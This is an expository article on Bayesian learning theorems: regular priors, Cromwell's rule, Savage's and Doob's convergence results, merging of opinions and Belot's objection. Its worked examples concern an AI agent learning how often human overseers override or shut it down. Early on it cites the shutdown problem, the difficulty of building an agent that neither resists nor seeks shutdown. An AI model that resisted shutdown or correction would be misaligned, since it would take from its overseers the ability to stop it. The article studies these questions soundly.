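# Do Bayesian learners with regular priors come to true beliefs about human intervention?

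## Regular priors, evidence and human intervention

Bayesian epistemology studies how beliefs that come in degrees should respond to evidence. A Bayesian learner, which may be a scientist or an artificial agent, assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to each claim it considers and revises these probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before taking a body of evidence into account, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards. A prior is *regular* when it assigns positive probability to every possibility in a stated class, so that the learner rules none of them out in advance. Starting with a result that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, mathematicians have proved that, under various conditions, learners with regular priors come to believe the truth and agree with one another given enough evidence.

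Whether these theorems cover an agent's beliefs about human intervention matters in the debate over whether people could shut down a misbehaving artificial agent. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, argued that it is hard to design a competent agent that neither resists nor seeks having its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replied in part that an agent which learns from a request to stop may well come to favour stopping. On one view of such learning, a regular prior plus evidence is enough for the agent to reach true beliefs. Others consider the theorems' guarantee too weak to rely on. The philosopher Gordon Belot called the convergence theorems a liability for Bayesianism, a criticism that *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, sets out and rejects.

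An intervention here is any human act that overrides, pauses or stops the agent. A shutdown is an intervention after which the agent does not continue.

### Learning from one override

Suppose an agent writes software in small steps while a person watches and can interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, interrupt it in about 5 percent of work steps, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that its overseer is a new user or an experienced one, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. The overseer then interrupts a step.

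Bayesians hold that the agent should now *conditionalize*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as a two-stage procedure in which the agent assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence excludes, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Before conditionalizing, the agent had four possibilities to consider.

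| Possibility | Before the step | After the override |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is 5 percent, override | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.025 / 0.07 = 0.357 |
| Rate is 5 percent, no override | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 |
| Rate is 9 percent, override | 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 | 0.045 / 0.07 = 0.643 |
| Rate is 9 percent, no override | 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455 | 0 |

The two surviving possibilities had a joint probability of 0.07, so the agent divides each by 0.07. Its probability for the 9 percent hypothesis rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. Bayes' theorem packs the same calculation into one line. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

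P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E),

which here is 0.09 × 0.5 / 0.07.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Conditionalization multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio. An override has a ratio of 0.09/0.05, or 1.8, in favour of the higher rate, so even odds become 1.8 to 1. A step without an override has a ratio of 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, so it slightly favours the lower rate. About fourteen steps without an override cancel the effect of one override.

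The example assumes that the overseer intervenes at a fixed rate, but a real overseer's rate can change. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions per session in its internal use of Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If all of an agent's hypotheses describe constant rates, none of them fits such a decline.

### Cromwell's rule

If the agent instead starts with probability 0 for the 9 percent hypothesis, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is 0.09 × 0, so the posterior is 0. It stays 0 no matter how many more overrides the agent observes.

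Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought this unreasonably rigid and proposed an extra requirement that a learner give no value probability zero when a quantity can take only finitely many values. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* reports a version from Lindley's later book that also forbids probability 1. Both versions make an exception for what logic can settle, such as the millionth digit of π, which nobody need keep an open mind about once it has been calculated.

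Lindley describes a learner who is certain that each digit in a sequence of zeros and ones independently has a one-half chance of being a one. After seeing a hundred zeros in a row, the learner still assigns a probability of one half to the next digit being a one. The ordinary rules of probability allow this, which is why Lindley wanted to add to them.

Another argument for regularity comes from John Kemeny and Abner Shimony, who showed in 1955 that a learner who violates it will accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a weak Dutch book, a set of bets that cannot bring a gain and may bring a loss. For example, a learner who assigns probability 0 to an override would see no cost in giving away a ticket that pays $100 if an override occurs. How bad this is remains open to dispute, since the learner may never lose anything.

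The more influential argument generalises Lindley's complaint. It holds that a learner who gives a claim zero prior probability stubbornly refuses to believe it whatever the evidence. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) traces versions of this argument to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Easwaran objects that a probability of zero is sure to stay at zero only if the evidence itself had positive probability. Several accounts of conditional probability allow a learner to update on evidence to which it had given probability zero, and such an update can raise another claim from zero. If nobody can ever receive such evidence, Easwaran sees nothing stubborn in the refusal. His reply is fair for claims of infinite precision, such as that a rate equals some exact real number. It does little to defend an agent that excluded the 9 percent hypothesis from a list of two and then met hundreds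 of overrides, each of which it had considered possible.

Regularity constrains the prior and cannot apply unchanged to the posterior, because conditionalizing assigns probability zero to possibilities that the evidence rules out, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

### Three things called regularity

A regular prior gives positive probability to every possibility, so whether a prior is regular depends on what counts as a possibility. The literature on learning uses "regular" for at least three conditions, and a prior can meet one while failing another.

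A prior can be regular over a countable list of hypotheses, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. For an endless list, the hypotheses can have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, states the more general result that for any countable collection of events closed under finite unions and complements, some countably additive prior gives every non-empty event in it positive probability. (Countable additivity means that the probability that one of an endless series of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.) One way to build such a prior is to pick one possibility from each non-empty event and weight the picks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pruss suggests that a learner may need no more than this, because a fixed language can describe only countably many situations.

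A prior may instead be regular over finite records of observations. For an overseen agent, a record is a string such as "override, quiet, quiet", and regularity means that no such string has probability zero. This keeps Bayes' theorem from dividing by zero, but it does not ensure that the agent learns anything. An agent certain that the override rate is 5 percent gives that string a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, about 0.045, and gives every other finite string a positive probability too, but no string will move it from 5 percent. Lindley's stubborn learner was also unable to learn, although it had given the hundred zeros a positive probability, one half to the hundredth power.

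Regularity over a list of hypotheses also does not guarantee regularity over records. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, "the overseer always intervenes" and "the overseer never intervenes", and gives each a probability of 0.5. A record with one override and one step without intervention has probability zero under both, so Bayes' theorem gives no posterior.

When the unknown is a rate that could be any number from 0 to 1, the natural condition is regularity over intervals, which means that every range of rates with some width gets positive probability. Lindley's equivalent for continuous quantities is a probability density that is never zero. The simplest case is the uniform prior, under which the probability of an interval equals its length, so a rate between 4 and 6 percent gets probability 0.02. After 100 steps without an override, an agent with this prior gives probability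 1/102 to an override at the next step, while Lindley's stubborn learner would still give it one half.

The uniform prior gives probability zero to every exact rate, including 5 percent and zero, because a single point has no length. An agent with this prior will never give a zero rate any probability, however long the overseer goes without intervening, although it will grow ever more confident that the rate is small. A designer who wanted the agent to be able to become confident that the rate is zero could reserve, say, a tenth of the prior for that hypothesis and spread the rest over the interval.

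Even so, the agent has considered only fixed rates. Lindley pointed out that if ones and zeros alternate, such a learner keeps predicting about one half, when the obvious prediction is that the next symbol will differ from the last. A model in which each symbol depends on the one before fixes this but misses a pattern that repeats every three places. Models with longer memory have the same problem, because each gives zero density to the patterns that the next one adds.

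### Why some points must get zero

A prior cannot avoid the difficulty by giving a little probability to every rate between 0 and 1. Fewer than *n* rates can each have a probability above 1/*n*, or the total would exceed 1. For example, at most one rate can have a probability above 1/2, and at most two can have a probability above 1/3. Any positive number exceeds 1/*n* for some *n*, so one can list all the rates with positive probability by going through *n* = 2, 3, 4 and so on, adding the finitely many new ones each time. There are too many rates between 0 and 1 to list in this way, so all but a countable set of them must have probability zero.

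The proof assumes that probabilities are ordinary real numbers. Lewis and Skyrms proposed to save regularity by admitting infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Easwaran answers that this does not remove the stubbornness, because a hypothesis with an infinitesimal prior still has an infinitesimal posterior after any evidence that had an ordinary positive probability. If an agent learns about its overseer from finite records, each with an ordinary positive probability, an infinitesimal prior is in practice as hard to revise as a prior of zero.

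### Bounded priors and rate floors

Regularity requires probabilities above zero but sets no minimum, so they can be very small. A *bounded prior* gives every hypothesis in a stated finite list at least some fixed probability ε. In the earlier example of overseers with rates of 5 and 9 percent, suppose one agent begins with probability 0.1 for the higher rate and another with one in a million. Both priors are regular over the list, but with ε set at 0.1, only the first agent's prior is bounded. Each override multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.8, so the first agent needs 4 overrides in a row before it considers the higher rate more likely than not, and the second needs 24.

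Every regular prior over a finite list of hypotheses has a smallest probability, so it satisfies some positive lower bound ε. If we fix ε beforehand, we can say how much evidence would suffice for every learner whose prior meets that bound. Regularity alone isn't enough for this, because a learner could always have started with a smaller probability. No prior over an infinite list can satisfy such a bound. A bound of 0.01, for example, allows at most a hundred hypotheses, and if the priors follow the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, the twentieth hypothesis already has a probability below one in a million.

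A *rate floor* is a lower limit on the intervention rates that the learner considers possible. It restricts which hypotheses the learner considers, whereas a bounded prior restricts how much probability each one gets. A learner that divides its prior evenly between a rate of 5 percent and a rate of one in a million has a bounded prior, with ε as high as 0.5, but its rate floor is one in a million. A learner that spreads its prior uniformly over all rates from 1 percent upwards has a rate floor of 1 percent but not a bounded prior, because there is no finite list of hypotheses to which a bound could apply.

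The floor on the intervention rate determines how soon evidence is likely to appear. An overseer who intervenes in 1 percent of steps has a 0.63 probability of intervening at least once in 100 steps, compared with 0.0001 for one who intervenes once in a million steps. But a prior with a floor of 1 percent is not regular, because it assigns probability zero to the whole interval from 0 to 1 percent. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the agent's posterior will concentrate near 1 percent and never go below it.

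### How often, and what it indicates

Besides learning how likely an intervention is, the agent needs a belief about what an intervention indicates about its own conduct. Thorstad distinguishes the two, noting that a request to shut down changes both the agent's probability that the button will be pressed and its expectations of what would happen if it carried on.

Two agents can agree about how often an overseer intervenes but disagree about whether an intervention is evidence of a fault. Suppose each agent believes that one in ten of its steps is faulty, at random, and that the overseer overrides 5 percent of all steps. Agent A thinks the overseer stops 41 percent of the faulty steps and 1 percent of the sound ones, while Agent B thinks the overseer stops 5 percent of each kind. After an override, A's probability that the step was faulty rises from 0.10 to 0.82 (0.041 divided by 0.05),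 while B's stays at 0.10.

A log of overrides, however long, cannot show which agent is right, because both sets of beliefs assign the same probability to every possible log. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays at 1. An agent could learn the intervention rate to several decimal places and still be wrong about what interventions mean. To distinguish A's hypothesis from B's, it would need independent evidence of which steps were faulty.

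## The case that regular learners converge

Most disagreements are easier to settle than the one between Agents A and B. If two hypotheses assign different probabilities to what an agent will observe, the evidence tends to favour the true one more strongly as observations accumulate. Several theorems build on this idea, and together they make a strong case that a learner with a regular prior will come close to the truth.

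### Savage's theorem

Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, considers a person who is about to make a long series of observations and has a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. In section 3.6 he assumes the following:

- The list is finite, and every hypothesis on it has a positive prior probability.
- Each observation has finitely many possible values. (Savage adds this only to keep the mathematics simple.)
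- Under each hypothesis, the observations are independent and all have the same distribution.
- No two hypotheses give the observations the same distribution.

Savage requires independence only within each hypothesis. The learner does not know which hypothesis is true, so an override can still lead it to expect more overrides.

Call the true hypothesis H1 and one of its rivals H2. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by its likelihood ratio, so after *n* observations with likelihood ratios r1, r2, …, rn,

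posterior odds = prior odds × r1 × r2 × … × rn.

Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln r1 + ln r2 + … + ln rn.

If H1 is true, the terms ln r1, ln r2 and so on are independent and have the same distribution. The weak law of large numbers therefore applies to them. As *n* grows, their average is ever more likely to lie close to its expected value, which is

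D = sum over x of P(x given H1) × ln[P(x given H1) / P(x given H2)].

Savage called this quantity information, but most writers now call it the *relative entropy* of H1 with respect to H2. The first *n* observations add about *n* × D to the log odds. More exactly, for any small margin δ, the probability that the combined likelihood ratio exceeds e^(n(D − δ)) tends to 1 as *n* grows.

Savage shows that D is positive by considering the inverted ratio, P(x given H2) / P(x given H1). To find its expected value when H1 is true, we multiply it by P(x given H1) and add up over all values of x. The multiplication leaves P(x given H2), and these probabilities sum to 1, so the expected value is 1. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average logarithm of a varying quantity is less than the logarithm of its average. The expected logarithm of the inverted ratio is therefore below ln 1, which is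 0. Inverting a ratio reverses the sign of its logarithm, so D, the expected logarithm of the original ratio, is above 0. D could be 0 only if the ratio never varied, which would mean that both hypotheses gave the observations the same distribution.

So for any factor, however large, the probability that the true hypothesis's posterior exceeds H2's by that factor tends to 1. The same holds for every other rival, and since there are finitely many, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis tends to 1.

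Savage treats separately the case in which some observation is possible under the truth but impossible under a rival hypothesis, because one such observation refutes the rival. Suppose the rival is that the overseer never intervenes, when in fact the overseer overrides 10 percent of tasks. The probability of at least one override in *n* tasks is 1 − 0.9^n, which passes 99 percent at the 44th task.

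Any prior above zero adds a fixed term to the calculation, while the contribution of the evidence keeps growing. Savage concluded that a person with plenty of relevant data is "almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth", and that the person can know this in advance. His proof also works under each hypothesis on the list separately, so if one of them correctly describes the overseer, convergence is highly probable given how the overseer actually behaves, as well as in the learner's own view.

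### Overrides at 10 percent against 1 percent

Suppose an overseer overrides 10 percent of an agent's tasks, and the agent considers two hypotheses, a rate of 10 percent and a rate of 1 percent. It begins badly, with a probability of one in a million for the truth. Each override multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.10/0.01, or 10. Each task without an override multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909. Hence

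D = 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 0.909 = 0.2303 − 0.0858 = 0.1445.

The agent's log odds start at about −13.8 and are expected to rise by 0.1445 per task. The expected log odds reach zero, or even odds, after 13.8/0.1445 tasks, or about 96. A probability of 99 percent means odds of 99 to 1, or log odds of 4.6, which the expected log odds reach after (13.8 + 4.6)/0.1445 tasks, or about 128.

The same calculation for other priors shows how little a bad start costs.

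| Prior probability of the true rate | Tasks to even odds | Tasks to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0 | 32 |
| One in a thousand | 48 | 80 |
| One in a million | 96 | 128 |
| One in a billion | 144 | 176 |
| One in a trillion | 192 | 224 |

Making the prior a thousand times smaller adds only about 48 tasks, because the number of tasks depends on the logarithm of the prior.

These figures are averages, and individual results vary a good deal with so few tasks. An agent that initially gave the true rate a probability of one in a million gives it 99.4 percent after seeing 13 overrides in 128 tasks, but only 94 percent after seeing 12. The chance that the agent has reached 99 percent is roughly one half by task 128 and about 95 percent by task 250.

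Relative entropy also depends on which hypothesis is true. If the overseer's true override rate is 1 percent, and the agent gave that rate the one-in-a-million prior, D is only 0.071. The agent needs about 194 tasks to reach even odds and 259 to reach 99 percent. It learns mainly from the absence of overrides, and each task without one is weak evidence. Rates far below 1 percent can slow learning much more.

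### Doob's theorem and endless lists

Savage assumes that the overseer has a fixed rate and the learner has a finite list. Joseph Doob's work on martingales, a class of random processes, removes the need for both restrictions. Stewart and Nielsen give the result in a general form in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. It applies to any claim whose truth the endless sequence of observations would settle, such as the claim that the long-run override rate exceeds 5 percent. Almost surely, the learner's posterior probability for the claim tends to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

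"Almost surely" here means that the learner's own prior assigns probability 1 to its beliefs converging to the truth. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives Doob's 1949 version for an unknown quantity, in which the posterior concentrates at the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

The proof relies on the fact that a learner who conditionalizes cannot expect its probability for a claim to rise or fall. Suppose an agent gives equal probability to override rates of 10 percent and 1 percent. Its probability of an override at the next task is 0.055. An override would raise its probability for the higher rate to 0.909, and a task without one would lower it to 0.476. Weighted by their probabilities, these two posteriors average 0.5, the starting value. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and Doob proved that a martingale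 that stays within fixed bounds almost surely converges. When the observations eventually decide the claim, the posterior can only converge to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

A guarantee by the learner's own lights may sound weak, but a regular prior over a countable list strengthens it. Let F be the event that the learner fails to converge to the true hypothesis. The learner's probability for F is

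p1 × P1(F) + p2 × P2(F) + …,

where p1, p2 and so on are the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, and P1(F), P2(F) and so on are the probabilities of F under each of them. By Doob's theorem this sum is zero. None of its terms is negative, so all of them are zero, and since every prior probability is positive, F must have probability zero under every hypothesis on the list. Whichever hypothesis is true, the learner converges with probability 1 according to that hypothesis. The list can be endless, and the rates can drift or follow a pattern. No other form of the affirmative case covers so much on so few assumptions about the overseer.

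The remaining condition is that an endless log would be enough to determine which hypothesis is true. From such a log, a learner could tell whether an overseer checks every tenth task more closely. But the learner might not be able to tell a constant intervention rate of 5 percent from a rate of 10 percent for the first thousand tasks and 5 percent afterwards, because only the first thousand observations bear on the difference.

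The argument from a list does not cover the uniform prior, because that prior gives each exact rate probability zero. The agent still converges at every rate, although Doob's theorem alone would allow it to fail at some of them. After *k* overrides in *n* tasks, the agent gives an override at the next task a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches the true rate. But Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that when the unknown has infinitely many dimensions, a learner can fail to converge even when its prior seems to allow for the true value.

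In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir extended convergence to the truth from events to the sentences of a formal language that includes arithmetic. Their learner is given the truth values of evidence sentences, and any two possible worlds must differ on at least one evidence sentence. Then, for every sentence of the language, the learner's posterior tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, again with probability 1 under the learner's own prior. The result covers generalisations that no finite amount of evidence can prove, such as "after every override there is eventually another".

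All these stronger theorems assume countable additivity. Cisewski and colleagues point out that Savage's proof does not need it, because the weak law of large numbers holds even when probabilities are only finitely additive.

### Merging of opinions

If two learners' beliefs both approach the truth, they also approach each other. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that learners come to agree under a condition that can be stated without a list of hypotheses. Stating their theorem requires two definitions.

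Let P and Q be two learners' probabilities for events in an endless sequence of observations. The *total variation distance* between them measures their greatest disagreement about any event:

d(P, Q) = the least upper bound, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the learners agree about everything. It is 1 if, for example, one of them is certain of an event to which the other gives probability zero.

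Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. If the reverse also holds, P and Q are mutually absolutely continuous: they give probability zero to exactly the same events, but can otherwise differ arbitrarily.

Blackwell and Dubins proved that if P and Q are countably additive, Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and both learners conditionalize on the same observations, then the total variation distance between their updated probabilities tends to 0 with Q-probability 1. Under mutual absolute continuity it also tends to 0 with P-probability 1, so each learner is certain that they will come to agree. (The theorem also has a technical condition on conditional probabilities, which always holds when each observation has finitely many values.)

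Two regular priors over the same countable list always meet the condition. Each learner's probability for an event A is a sum like the one for F above. Because the priors are all positive, the sum is zero only if A has probability zero under every hypothesis. This is true whatever the sizes of the priors, so both learners give probability zero to the same events.

Two learners' beliefs can fail to converge even if they agree about which finite records are possible. QuantEcon describes one agent who is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another who is certain that the figure is 75 percent. Both give every finite record of tosses a positive probability, but the first is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be 30 percent, and the second gives this probability zero. The total variation distance between their beliefs starts at 1 and stays there.

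The proof follows the ratio between the probabilities that the two learners gave to the record so far. Call this ratio Z_n, with Q's probability on top. Under P it is a martingale, so it settles towards a limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that Z converts P's probabilities for whole sequences into Q's, and that Z is greater than zero with Q-probability 1. After *n* observations, the learners' remaining disagreement about the future depends on the factor Z/Z_n. For the distance d_n between their updated probabilities,

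d_n = E(|Z − Z_n| given the record) / (2 × Z_n),

where E is the expected value according to P. As the record grows, the top of the fraction tends to zero and the bottom tends to a positive number. Put informally, if the learners still disagreed strongly about some future event, the coming observations would have to move the ratio a long way, and once the ratio has settled they no longer do.

Absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient, as Stewart and Nielsen note, citing a proof by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In *Merging and Testing Opinions*, Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) prove a version that also covers finitely additive probabilities, for learners who give every finite record a positive probability. They also show that two learners can satisfy all of Savage's axioms for rational preference, start with compatible opinions, and still disagree forever, because those axioms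 allow probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive.

Pomatto and colleagues describe a second way to read the theorem, in which Q can stand for the process that generates the observations instead of another learner's opinion. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, the learner's predictions eventually become accurate. A learner who gives the true process a prior probability of one in a million meets this condition, because any event with prior probability zero must also have probability zero under the true process.

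### The distant future and the next few tasks

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers every event, including those that take forever to play out. Kalai and Lehrer studied several senses in which opinions can merge, in a 1992 discussion paper published in 1994 as *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*. *Strong merging* is agreement about the whole future, as in Blackwell and Dubins. Miller and Sanchirico's *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging* describes *weak merging* as agreement about the next observation only. Noguchi (2015) describes it as agreement about events within any finite period, and adds that weak merging is enough for players in a repeated game to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Most later research has focused on weak merging.

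An agent with a uniform prior over the override rate shows the difference. Suppose the true rate is exactly 10 percent. The agent's forecast for the next task approaches 0.10, so the agent merges weakly with the truth. But under the true process, the long-run frequency is exactly 10 percent with probability 1, and the agent always assigns this event probability 0. The total variation distance between the agent and the truth is therefore 1 at every stage.

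Two agents with different smooth priors merge strongly with each other, but more slowly than their forecasts for the next observation converge. QuantEcon simulated one agent who expected a coin to land heads about 11 percent of the time and another who expected about 89 percent, with a true rate of 65 percent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between them was still 0.23. Their agreement follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which smooth priors lead to nearly the same bell-shaped posterior around the observed frequency. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this coin, because both agents assigned probability zero to a rate of exactly 65 percent.

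Near-term forecasts can converge even when strong merging fails completely. Suppose one agent gives every task a 10 percent chance of an override. Another gives the first task a 15 percent chance, the hundredth 10.5 percent and the ten-thousandth 10.05 percent, an excess at task *m* of 5 percent divided by the square root of *m*. Neither agent revises its forecasts. Their disagreement about the next task shrinks toward zero, but their total variation distance stays at 1. A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 implies that agents of this kind merge strongly only if the squared differences between their forecasts have a finite sum. Here the sum is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. If the excess were 5 percent divided by *m* itself, the sum would be finite and the agents would merge strongly.

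Weak merging is the relevant kind for most decisions under human oversight. An agent planning its next hundred tasks needs to predict how often its overseer will step in during those tasks, and an error about the exact limiting frequency doesn't affect that plan. Weak merging also requires weaker assumptions about the prior. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, studied a condition weaker than absolute continuity under which a slightly looser form of weak merging still holds.

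Even so, weak merging is far from guaranteed. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves that if two agents draw their priors at random, under a very permissive definition of "random", there is no chance that they will come to agree about the next observation. This result counts against any claim that Bayesian updating by itself produces agreement. It is a much weaker objection to the case for regular priors, because a designer who gives two agents the same list of hypotheses is not drawing their priors at random from all possible priors.

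### Two agents with one log

Savage offered his theorem as a partial answer to statisticians who thought personal probabilities were too subjective for science. Cisewski and colleagues explain that he understood objectivity as agreement about the truth that people reach through shared evidence. On this view, more data eventually outweighs differences between priors. Belot objects that such theorems leave learners too sure of their own success, but defenders don't think it is immodest to expect evidence to settle disputes.

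This would mean that someone designing an artificial agent doesn't need to get the prior exactly right. As long as the prior includes the truth among its hypotheses and doesn't give it an absurdly small probability, evidence would correct the remaining error. Suppose Agents C and D both consider two possible override rates, 10 percent and 1 percent. Agent C starts with a probability of one half for the higher rate, and Agent D starts with one in a million. Both read the same log, in which the overseer overrides exactly one task in ten.

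| Tasks in the log | Overrides | C's probability for 10 percent | D's probability for 10 percent | Total variation distance | Difference in forecasts for the next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.987 | 0.00008 | 0.99 | 0.089 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.9998 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 10 | over 0.9999 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.031 |
| 130 | 13 | over 0.9999 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

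With two hypotheses, the total variation distance equals the difference between the agents' probabilities for the higher rate. It rises before it falls because C learns the truth before D has overcome its prior. Someone who compared the agents after 60 tasks would find them further apart than at the start and might wrongly conclude that the shared evidence was driving them apart. The theorems guarantee eventual agreement but allow disagreement to grow first.

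The table also bounds the disagreement between many other agents. An agent whose prior for the higher rate lies between C's and D's will have a posterior between theirs after the same log, so after 130 such tasks all these agents agree to within 0.007. Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved a general version of this in 1990, which Stewart and Nielsen restate. It covers any finite set of mutually absolutely continuous priors, together with all their weighted averages. No two of the resulting opinions can be further apart than the two most distant opinions that result from the original priors, so almost surely they all merge at a common pace. A design team that can agree on a range of this kind, but not on a single prior, therefore does not have to choose one before the agent starts work.

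The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires both agents to see the same log. If C's overseer is strict, D's is lenient, and each agent sees only its own overrides, the theorem doesn't imply that their beliefs will converge. QuantEcon contrasts the theorem with Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, which concerns people who share a prior but have different private information.

A learner can determine more than the override rate if the log is more detailed. Agents A and B disagreed about what an override indicates. Agent A thought the overseer stops 41 percent of faulty steps and 1 percent of sound ones, while B thought it stops 5 percent of each. Suppose an inspector examines every step, whether or not the overseer stopped it, and records in the log whether it was faulty. The two hypotheses now assign different probabilities to the entries, so Savage's theorem applies. If A is right, D is about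 0.080 per step, and a learner that starts with even odds needs about 58 inspected steps on average to become 99 percent confident of A's view. If B is right, the learner needs about 64 on average to become 99 percent confident of B's view.

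## The objection that the theorems only report the learner's own confidence

By Doob's theorem, a learner converges to the truth with probability 1, but the probability is the learner's own. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that such a result does not show that rational Bayesians will reach the truth, but "only tells us that rational Bayesians are certain that [they] will" (quoted in Nielsen 2019, *Essays on Learning and Induction*). John Earman added in 1992 that the results have a "narcissistic character" and that the words "almost surely" can hide unpleasant facts.

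The agent that is certain of a 5 percent override rate illustrates the objection. No record can change its belief, yet Doob's theorem applies to it. If the true rate is 9 percent, every log with that long-run frequency is among the theorem's exceptions, because the agent's prior gives those logs probability zero.

The objection is weaker when the learner has a list of hypotheses and the truth is on it. As we saw, convergence then has probability 1 under each hypothesis on the list, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the learner's confidence in itself. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, describes a similar result for unknown chances. He calls a prior *consistent* at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around it with probability 1. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when each observation has finitely many possible values, a prior is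 consistent at a hypothesis exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. An agent whose prior is regular over intervals will therefore learn any fixed override rate, even if it gives each exact rate probability zero.

This result does not extend to observations with infinitely many possible values. Suppose the overseer types a reason with each override, with no limit on its length. The agent then has to learn the chances of infinitely many possible messages. Belot reports that for most sets of chances, in a sense of "most" explained below, most priors are almost certain not to converge to the truth.

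### A log that defeats the learner

Belot's main argument concerns hypotheses about the sequence of observations itself. In his example, a learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones and must judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, meaning that it eventually repeats one block forever. A simpler hypothesis of the same kind is that the overrides in a log eventually stop for good.

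Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to a steady overseer, who has a 10 percent chance of overriding it on each task, forever. It gives the other 0.5 to an overseer who behaves the same way through some last supervised task and then never intervenes again. If there is a last supervised task, the agent gives probability 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) to it being task *t*, so the probability that supervision lasts at least until task *n* is 1/*n*.

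An override at task *m* shows that supervision had not ended before then. Until that point both kinds of overseer behave alike, so the odds that the overrides will eventually stop become 1 to *m*. Each task without an override then raises these odds. The table shows one possible log from task 100 onwards.

| Event | Agent's probability that overrides eventually stop |
|---|---|
| Override at task 100 | 1.0 percent |
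| 111 tasks without an override | 99.0 percent |
| Override at task 212 | 0.5 percent |
| 125 tasks without an override | 99.1 percent |
| Override at task 338 | 0.3 percent |

The log can continue like this forever, with longer and longer gaps between overrides. The overrides never stop, so the hypothesis is false, but the agent repeatedly becomes 99 percent confident of it.

Many other agents have the same weakness. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about a hypothesis if, after any finite record, some continuation would take the hypothesis's probability above one half and another would take it below. For every such prior, some sequences move the posterior back and forth across one half forever, so it never converges to 0 or 1.

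An agent can avoid this only by reaching a point after which no evidence would change its mind. For example, an agent that gives probability zero to the overrides ever stopping is right about every log in which they continue, but it will never recognise that an overseer has stopped.

### What "topologically typical" means

Belot argues that such sequences not only exist but are typical, in a topological sense that doesn't involve probabilities. This sense can be explained with a game in which two players build an endless sequence of zeros and ones, taking turns to add a finite block. Player 1 wins if the finished sequence belongs to a given set A; otherwise Player 2 wins. The set A is *meagre*, or topologically small, exactly when Player 2 has a strategy that wins whatever Player 1 does. A property is *typical* if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

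In some sequences, the frequency of ones never converges but keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. One such sequence begins with a single one, then 2 zeros, 9 ones, 48 zeros, 300 ones and 2,160 zeros. The second run is twice as long as everything before it, the third three times as long, and so on. At the ends of the second to sixth runs, the frequency of ones is 0.33, 0.83, 0.17, 0.86 and 0.12, and later runs bring it closer to 0 and 1.

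Player 2 can always force a sequence of this kind. Whatever Player 1 writes, Player 2 adds enough zeros to bring the frequency of ones below 1/10, then on the next turn enough ones to raise it above 9/10, then enough zeros to bring it below 1/100, and so on. Sequences that oscillate this way are therefore typical, which makes sequences with a stable long-run frequency atypical.

Player 2 can defeat an open-minded learner by the same method, alternately adding blocks that raise the posterior above one half and blocks that lower it below one half. So the sequences on which the learner converges to the truth form a meagre set, and failure is topologically typical. But by Doob's theorem, the learner assigns probability zero to failing.

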